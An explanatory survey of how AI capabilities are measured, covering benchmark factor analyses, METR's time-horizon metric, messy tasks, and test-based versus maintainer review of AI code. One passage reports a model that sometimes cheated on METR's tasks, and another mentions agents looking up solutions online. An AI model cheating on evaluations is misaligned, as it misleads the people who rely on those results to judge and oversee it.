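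But the alternative differed from the ordinary model in two ways: it included size and used an S-shaped curve. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as when size was included. So the curve seems to have split the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. This is a reason to be cautious about one-factor results in general, since the choice of curve can turn one large factor into two of similar size.

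A simpler check in the same thesis shows more clearly that model size explains part of the common factor but leaves much of it unexplained. After Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component's share fell from about 62% to 49%. Ilić and Gignac had also found that size accounted for only about a quarter of the differences in their general factor. Models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount of training data and the quality of training, and these differences could also affect many tests at once.

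Kearns also tested whether his factors predicted performance on a part of the benchmark he had left out. Their average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for components like those Ruan and colleagues used, but chance could easily have produced a difference that large.

### One ability or many

Epoch distinguishes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers with enough money work on all of them.

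Suppose that coding and chemistry have nothing in common, and that three developers spend £1 million, £10 million and £100 million on each. The third developer's model will be best at both, and the first developer's will be worst at both. The scores will be as strongly correlated as if one ability produced them. To find out whether spending or a shared ability explains the correlation, someone would have to train a model on chemistry alone and see whether its coding improved.

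Psychologists have had much the same argument about *g*. Krakauer describes Godfrey Thomson's 1916 proposal that tests may correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 60 of them, picked at random. Any two tests share 36 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the largest component would account for 64% of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac found, even though this example includes no general ability.

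Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the common factor in AI reflects intelligence or achievement. A pupil with a good tutor in every subject may get high marks in all of them without learning faster than other pupils. As Chollet argued, enough training data can raise an AI system's skill in the same way.

Epoch finds some evidence for each of its two worlds. Early language models learned from general web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks, as one would expect if there were a single underlying ability. But Anthropic concentrated on multi-step coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if progress in one area automatically carried over to others. Epoch doesn't regard either point as strong evidence. It suggests testing models on an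 unusual benchmark they weren't trained on, but outsiders don't know what the training included, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

The difference matters to anyone using the index to predict performance outside the tests. If one ability underlies the scores, a model's score on familiar tasks should be a good predictor of how it will handle new kinds of task. If the abilities are separate, the score is a good predictor only for the kinds of task that developers are working on.

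The creativity results are hard to fit into either account. *AGC-Bench* found that a single factor accounted for 82% of the variance across six kinds of creative task, and for 77% after removing the effect of reasoning ability, and concludes that this factor isn't just reasoning. If so, there are at least two very broad abilities, and an index that combines them hides the difference between them. But adjusting for one measure of reasoning doesn't remove other advantages a model may have, such as more training or better data, so the creativity factor may still partly reflect these.

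### What the tests leave out

A common factor can only summarise the tests included in the analysis. Suppose nine tests of complicated problems all correlate with each other at 0.8, and a tenth test, which measures how well models handle a complex setting, is unrelated to any of them. The largest component still accounts for 74% of the variance in the ten tests. A researcher could report that one factor explains most of the differences in scores, even though that factor doesn't predict performance in the complex setting. With nine tests of each kind, correlated at 0.8 within each kind, the same models would produce two equally large components, each accounting for 41% of the variance, instead of a single dominant factor.

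Most benchmarks are closer to the first case. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism and are far from covering all economically useful work. A typical benchmark has fixed questions with answers a computer can check. This makes it cheap to run and easy to repeat, but nothing in it changes in response to what the model does. Epoch also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, which rate models by comparing them with one another. An agent's success in a market likewise depends on who else is trading, so a fixed difficulty and a single capability may not be enough to predict it.

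Some of the tests that contributed most to Epoch's second component require a model to act and observe the results. They include operating a computer (OSWorld), doing office work in a simulated company (The Agent Company) and building factories in the video game Factorio. These tasks mostly have stable rules, so they are complicated rather than complex, but they are closer to complex settings than exam questions are. The second component suggests that the general factor may describe such tasks less completely.

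Haznitrama and colleagues added three tests unlike the usual benchmarks. In one, a model sorts cards by a rule that it must infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box needlessly. In the third, Raven's matrices, it completes patterns. Ten models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. The general factor therefore extends to some tests that psychologists designed for a different purpose.

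The exception was the picture version of Raven's matrices, on which scores were almost unrelated to the average on standard benchmarks (0.09). With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference from the other tests, but the low figure is a reason not to assume that a new test will fit the pattern. A part that measures something else can also go unnoticed in a combined score of 0.86.

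A factor that ranks AI models consistently may still be unable to place people and models on the same scale, because the two often do badly in different conditions. Nine people who tried the text version of the matrices got about 44% right, while people in an earlier study got 81% right on the picture version. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. The two versions used different puzzles, so the comparison isn't exact. But across the tests for which Haznitrama and colleagues compared patterns of success, only two of the ten models tended to do worse in the same conditions as people. The other eight showed no such pattern or tended to do better where people did worse.

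### Several scores instead of one

A tester can report several abilities separately, as Epoch already does with its indexes for software engineering and mathematics. A more ambitious 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, *A Definition of AGI*, scores ten abilities and weights them equally. As Krakauer explains, they define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge below it, and narrower skills at the bottom.

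The ten scores contain much more information than their total. Suppose each ability is worth up to 10 points. One system scores 6 on every ability, and another scores 10 on six abilities and 0 on the other four. Both total 60, but only the first suits a job that needs at least 5 points in every ability, and only the second suits a job that needs 9 points in one of its strong areas.

Categories from human psychology also may not suit machines. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort their benchmarks into abilities from the same theory, including reasoning, mathematical knowledge, and reading and writing. Kearns reports that they could not get an acceptable fit and settled for a general factor plus one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. But nobody had designed those benchmarks to measure the separate abilities, and tests designed to do so might distinguish them better.

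Another approach, ADeLe, describes both tasks and systems with scales of demand. The ADeLe Team objects that an ordinary benchmark score depends on an arbitrary mix of questions. Relying on such a score also means assuming that test conditions match those in which people will use the system, which is unlikely for a model that people use for all sorts of work. Rating what each task requires lets evaluators compare those requirements with what a system can do.

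Suppose tasks are rated from 0 to 5 on how much reasoning they need and how much knowledge they need. System X can handle reasoning up to level 4 but knowledge only up to level 1, and system Y can do the reverse. Only X can handle a logic puzzle that needs level 3 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, and only Y can handle a question about an obscure tax rule that needs level 1 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. Both systems' levels add up to 5, so the total can't be used to predict which system will do better on either task.

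These predictions don't require anyone to decide how important reasoning is compared with knowledge, because each task determines what it needs. Ranking X and Y overall would still require weighting the two abilities. Tasks are also harder to rate beforehand when other people adapt. A trader may need only simple reasoning to beat her rivals in the first week, but the same job demands much more once they have worked out her strategy.

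## How AI agents do when the setting is open-ended or unpredictable

Unlike an exam question, most work changes while a model is doing it. Developers now use language models as agents by connecting them to software, called a scaffold, that lets a model run commands, see the results and choose its next step. A ranking based on exam questions would be more useful if the same models also led at this kind of work, especially where the setting changes or reacts to them. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which has timed people on software tasks, given agents the same tasks, and studied how much its results depend on the tasks being tidy.

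### Measuring agents by human working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's single metric for agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

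The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. In a task of about an hour, the agent writes a program to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster. Most of the longer tasks come from the HCAST collection, and seven eight-hour problems in AI research come from RE-Bench. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR set the length of each of these at the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

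The probability that an agent completes a task is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, but with human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the models' scores. One agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other agents did.

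An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, which is about average for METR's tasks, has a 77% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 23% chance of completing an eight-hour one. It has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 24 minutes, which is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 50% horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

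Most of these tasks are complicated in Snowden and Boone's sense. METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The problem, such as a bug, doesn't change while the agent works on it. Even so, the time a task takes people only roughly predicts whether an agent will succeed. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

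A horizon also depends on whose completion times are used to calculate it. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on a few real problems in METR's own code. One required writing simple comments in ten files. The staff who maintained the code needed less than five minutes, a contractor who had never seen it needed about an hour and a half, and AI models failed all 30 attempts. On these problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models succeeded about as often as expected from the contractors' times. The same models would therefore have had much shorter horizons if the maintainers' times had been used.

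### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to go looking for information. To test this, they rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors that make real work messy, which fall roughly into five groups:

| What makes the task messy | Factors |
| --- | --- |
| The setting moves or reacts | It changes even if the agent does nothing; other agents or programs exploit weak play; the work needs coordination in real time; it is hard to tell which effects are the agent's own |
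| Mistakes are costly | A needed resource runs out; the agent can't easily start again; early mistakes can do permanent damage |
| Success is hard to judge | The scoring isn't fully automatic; the instructions don't fully explain it; the result must serve an unstated purpose; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| The agent must learn or adapt | It has to seek information; the situation is novel; it must modify itself or its tools; it must improve itself |
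| The work is real | The task comes from a real problem or represents a whole one |

Each factor that applies adds one point. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

By this count, a King's Day stall like the one Appelo describes would score at least 8. The child has limited stock and can't start the day again. The crowd changes, and hagglers and thieves take advantage of mistakes. A slow afternoon could be due to the prices or the weather. She has to find out what people will pay, nobody tells her whether she is right, and the customers are real. An agent's 16-hour horizon would come from software tasks, so it gives little reason to expect the agent to run the stall at a profit, even though the work takes only about a day and looks easy on length alone.

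Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional messiness factor went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If length alone suggests a 60% chance of success on a task of average messiness, four more factors would reduce it to about 28%. But messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that Kwa and colleagues were trying to account for, and the linear trend can't hold far beyond the tasks in the suite. For a research paper, it would predict a drop of 47 to 96 percentage points, which would put most agents' success rates below zero.

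Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks that take people less than an hour into a cleaner and a messier group. Success rates in both groups rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, and the researchers found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was slower or had stopped. This counts against the idea that AI companies have only made their models better at tidy puzzles. It also suggests that a later model that does much better on clean tasks will usually do better on somewhat messy ones too.

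The result has limits. Two contractors and one researcher rated the tasks, using factors that METR had picked partly because they seemed hard for current models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, so there were few short, messy ones to compare. The score gives every factor equal weight, so a task with unclear scoring in four different ways counts as much as one in which a rival reacts to the agent. Only the four factors in the first group come close to what Snowden and Boone mean by complex. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task required an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. A few required the agent to write code that could withstand an adversary, and newer models were much better at defeating an opposing strategy, but an opponent that follows a program is easier to figure out than a trader who is also learning.

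### Exploring an unknown system

Snowden and Boone advise people in complex settings to probe first, and some of METR's tasks test this skill. In two of them, the agent has to discover a hidden mathematical function with a limited number of probes. Kwa and colleagues say these tasks were among the hardest for models, given their length. The function never changes, so the tasks are complicated problems with hidden rules, like the handball team problem in MicroDYN. They are a much better test of whether an agent can explore with few probes than of whether it can cope with a system that adapts to those probes.

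Agents also tended to assume that they already knew what they needed. In one task, METR told them that a manual for an unfamiliar program was available, but they typically guessed at commands first and read the manual only after getting an error. In another, they had to open a file in an unknown encoding and tried one encoding after another. Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

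Newer models were better at changing course. Kwa and colleagues classified a sample of failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up early or submitted an unchecked answer in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two models failed at different tasks, and o1's failures came from harder ones, so this doesn't show that o1 gives up more readily. The drop in repetition does suggest that models were becoming less likely to persist with failed actions, which would make them fail in a changing environment.

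People and models don't always find the same kinds of mess difficult. One task was to find a fact in a collection of research papers. METR made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the name of the report from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", failed to find them because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the file more often. There were only about a hundred attempts in total, so chance could explain the increase. But nothing suggests that the changes hurt o1 as they hurt people, so testers can't assume that what confuses people will confuse a model in the same way.

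### Horizons in other kinds of work

If an agent's horizon were about the same in every field, one number would describe it well. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found very large differences:

| Kind of work | Longest horizons, early to mid 2025 | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, competition mathematics and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
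| Operating a computer or website on screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Estimated by a separate method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The models that could do two hours of programming could handle only a minute or two of clicking through menus. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so some of the gap may come from poor tools rather than difficulty deciding what to do. Because horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, METR put them about two years behind, and a fiftyfold gap does take nearly two years to close if horizons double every four months.

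Driving is the closest of these to a complex setting, because other drivers and pedestrians react to the car. It also improved most slowly. A horizon that doubles every 20 months will be eight times as long after five years, while one that doubles every four months will be about 33,000 times as long. But the figures for driving come from one company's product, and a car has to be far more reliable than a program that an engineer will check. Either of these could account for the slow progress as much as how other people react to the car.

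In some fields the metric doesn't work at all. A model's success at answering questions about a video hardly depends on the video's length, perhaps because many questions take a similar number of steps however long the video is. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether o1 could do it. METR excluded from its main analysis any benchmark on which most models' success depended too weakly on task length. This is a reasonable way to avoid meaningless numbers, but it means that the agreement between fields comes partly from selecting those that suit the metric.

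METR expects AI time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also notes that the benchmarks mostly don't test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Both jobs consist largely of dealing with people who react to what the worker does.

### Whether the same models lead

Models can have different horizons in different fields and still rank in the same order. If computer use cut every model's horizon by a factor of 50, the ranking would not change. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for six models on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The order was the same except that GPT-4o and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were nearly tied on SWE-bench, swapped places. But the gaps between models were very different. The horizon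 of o1 was 6 times that of Claude 3 Opus on METR's tasks and 62 times on SWE-bench, partly because SWE-bench's time estimates were too low for easy tasks.

The agreement is weaker between HCAST and RE-Bench. RE-Bench scores solutions to seven research problems by their quality, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours.

| Model | Success on HCAST | Success on RE-Bench |
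| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 46% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 38% | 5% |

The same two models take the top two places on both HCAST and RE-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came third on HCAST but sixth on RE-Bench, behind two older versions of Claude. RE-Bench has only seven problems, with about eight attempts at each, so a score of 4% is about two successes and 11% is about six. A difference that small could easily be luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the steep drop on RE-Bench from the second model to the third, since they are only three points apart on HCAST.

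Scores also depend on the scaffold. When METR (2026) switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The order didn't change, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times that of o3 with one system and 2.1 times with the other. Chance could account for much of this difference, because the horizon estimates are uncertain. But METR also compared success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did better with the old software by more than chance would explain. A score therefore describes a model together with its tools, so someone choosing between two models with similar scores would have to test each with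 the tools they plan to use.

All of these comparisons are between sets of programming or research tasks with fixed rules. They suggest that models usually keep their ranking when the tasks change within the complicated class, at least when their performance differs widely. They can't show whether the ranking would hold in a market or a negotiation.

### Tasks longer than a day

Agents have improved so much that METR has few tasks hard enough to tell them apart. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

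The new suite changed the gaps between models' horizons much more than the models' order. The horizon of the late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon therefore went from 16 to 59 times as long as GPT-4's, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from about fivefold to sevenfold a year. METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had also affected its estimates. Since May 2026, its chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

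METR (2026) had another problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. They measure slightly different things, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. An employer who wants the work done properly would use the first figure, but it may understate what the model can do.

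Equal proportional increases in time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

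ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human times. If METR hired unusually fast or slow people, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the models alike doesn't change their order or how fast they improve. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could still matter.

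### When nobody can check the answer automatically

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

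In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result would mean more with a comparison to tests designed by people, because researchers may also reject most of their colleagues' ideas. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said much more work was needed to understand why.

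These tasks are open-ended without being complex. A philosophical argument doesn't change while the model reads it, but it is hard to score because no program can check whether the score is right. This may matter more for current AI than whether the setting changes. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a computer can check the result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that other kinds of task may not have seen the same acceleration.

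If AI agents struggle in messy settings because success is hard to score, they could do better in a complex setting with a clear score than in a static one without. A trading agent gets its profit or loss every day, although luck affects the total and rivals adapt, while someone criticizing a philosophical argument may never find out whether she was right. Messiness scores combine complexity with the lack of a clear score, so they can't show which of the two explains the difficulty.

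### Real work in companies

Benchmarks may also overstate agents' abilities because they are limited to tasks that testers can score easily. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He says the length of tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

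METR largely agrees with him about the size of the gap. It warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs and need less background knowledge. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

The main disagreement is over whether agents are improving as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on both up to May 2025, whereas Naam sees performance on real work falling further behind. The trend affects a forecast much more than the size of today's gap does. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that agents would reach a horizon of one working month in 4.8 years. A starting horizon half as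 long would add 0.6 years to that estimate, and a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

Figures from real work are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but harder to interpret than results from a fixed test. Employees choose what to give an agent, and if they hand over harder jobs as it improves, its success rate could stay level while its ability rises. Its success rate can also rise without any gain in ability, because people learn to avoid giving it jobs it does badly. Five months is also a short time to measure a trend.

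An agent can complete its task and still cause problems elsewhere, for example by clearing one warehouse's backlog by sending lorries to a second warehouse, which then runs late. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue for judging an AI's decision by its contribution to the whole system, after people have responded and delays have had their effect. They say that AI's power is still unverified in real industrial systems of this kind. Their three industrial case studies, in online retail, manufacturing and telecommunications, are meant to show the value of their own framework, and the group has ties to a company, OptiMax AI. The studies are better evidence of what a test should include than of how well agents do.

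METR's tasks provide no evidence about how agents handle crises, which Snowden classes as chaotic. Each task gives the agent a defined job and a standard for success, but in a crisis part of the work is deciding what the job is. A test for crises would have to let the agent act before the situation makes sense, then score how soon it got the situation to a point where its actions had predictable results. An agent that acted fast and happened to be right could also score high, so the test would need many different emergencies to separate skill from luck.

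## Measuring progress toward general AI by formula or by judgement

A tester can grade an AI agent's work by running automatic checks or by asking experts whether it is good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two methods on the same work in a small experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already done these jobs, taking 1.3 hours on average.

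For the automatic grade, METR ran the tests that the human authors had written for their own versions, which the agent hadn't seen. The agent passed all of a job's tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 attempts and judged whether the project could merge each one, meaning add it to its code, without substantial extra work. None was good enough. These are the faults they found:

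| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code doesn't do its main job correctly | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed the tests had nearly as many faults outside the main function as those that failed. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of fault.

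The experiment had only four passing attempts, too few to show how often passing code is fit to use. If half of such code were fit, all four would be unfit about 6% of the time, but if a fifth were fit, this would happen 41% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than many software teams.

A verdict of "not mergeable" also doesn't show how close an attempt came. METR's staff roughly estimated that a person could repair the passing attempts in 26 minutes on average, a third of the time the jobs originally took. An employer might still want such an attempt, even though it scores zero on review.

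### Larger comparisons

METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, so each one also had an automatic grade.

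The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

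The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, on METR's measure, was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a review. The result is therefore a reason to interpret test scores cautiously, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't have met the maintainers' standards.

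The grading method can also affect how models compare. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, a difference that testing whether code works won't show. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes refactoring jobs, which involve reorganising code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these jobs on tests alone. When graders also used a rubric, a list of what a good solution should have, the scores were much lower and further apart.

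Human judgement can become part of a formula, as it did in a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote the criteria for 150 jobs. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would accept it. The others have weights. A change that meets every blocker scores the percentage of the weight it earns, but a change that fails any blocker scores zero. A program checks most of the criteria, and a language model judges matters such as readability.

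In one job, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the same place. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each would go to the new place, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

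Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest jobs. These figures come from a vendor whose product such a benchmark can help advertise. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that gives zero to runs where the agent looked up the solution online, and notes that Cognition has since replaced it with version 2.0.

Some of the gap between test results and reviewers' judgements comes from bad tests, which a tester can fix without asking anyone to judge the work as a whole. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed the automatic result in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote the checks by hand, and in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which inherited its tests from existing projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) had recommended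 SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified because models had increasingly seen the older benchmark's problems in training.

Better tests don't help much when the job is vague. *sudo L7* (2026) tests agents on work like that of a staff engineer, a senior programmer who is responsible for an area rather than a well-defined problem. The strongest agents passed only about half of their attempts.

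### The weaknesses of human grading

Expert review takes a lot of time. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours finding out why projects had not merged 326 fixes involving AI agents, or about 18 minutes per fix. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each job, so the benchmark took over 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person.

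*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of them, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%, though maintainers may have read others without commenting. Reviewing AI-generated code may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

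Reviewers also disagree. The maintainers in METR's second comparison rejected 32% of human-written changes that their own projects had previously accepted, although they rated the average human-written change as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Adding reviewers reduces wrongful rejections only slowly. If all of those changes deserved to be accepted and each reviewer independently rejected good changes 32% of the time, a majority of three reviewers would still reject 24% of good changes, and a majority of five would reject 19%.

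Bias is hard to tell from a real difference in quality when reviewers know who wrote the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 AI and 953 human changes meant to make programs faster. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of the AI changes and 53% of the human ones. The AI code may have been worse, or reviewers may have trusted it less. They merged approved changes at almost the same rate, 95% for AI and 96% for humans. Human authors sometimes merged their own changes without approval, and when the researchers counted only merges by somebody else, the rates for the two groups were similar, at 39% and 35%.

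Whether a project merges a change is a poor measure of the change's quality. Of 30 merged performance fixes that the same researchers tested, 9 gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Projects also turn down good work. Alam and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons for not merging a fix was that somebody else had already solved the problem. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually reviewed 717 AI changes and concluded that the outcome alone isn't enough to judge an agent, partly because people may have helped finish the changes that succeeded.

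Tracking what happens to the code afterwards is a slower but more informative test. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed code by five commercial agents and comparable people for 90 days after merging. Projects undid Codex's changes half as often as human ones, but undid Devin's 1.3 times as often. None of the agents' code needed more maintenance per line than people's. These results are more favourable to AI than the reviews, but people may have given the agents easier jobs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that how researchers measure the survival of such code can determine whether it looks better or worse than human code.

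### How people decide whether an AI is an AGI

Deciding whether a system has reached AGI requires far more judgement than evaluating a piece of code, and large sums have depended on that decision. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any OpenAI declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. The announcement included neither the names of the panel's members nor criteria for their decision.

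*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) lists earlier attempts to decide what counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, a 2023 agreement set a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors.

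The profit test comes closest to a single metric. It has some connection to complex settings, since a company earns its profits in markets where customers and rivals react. But profit depends on prices, competition and advertising as well as on what a system can do, and a company could make $100 billion from a very narrow product.

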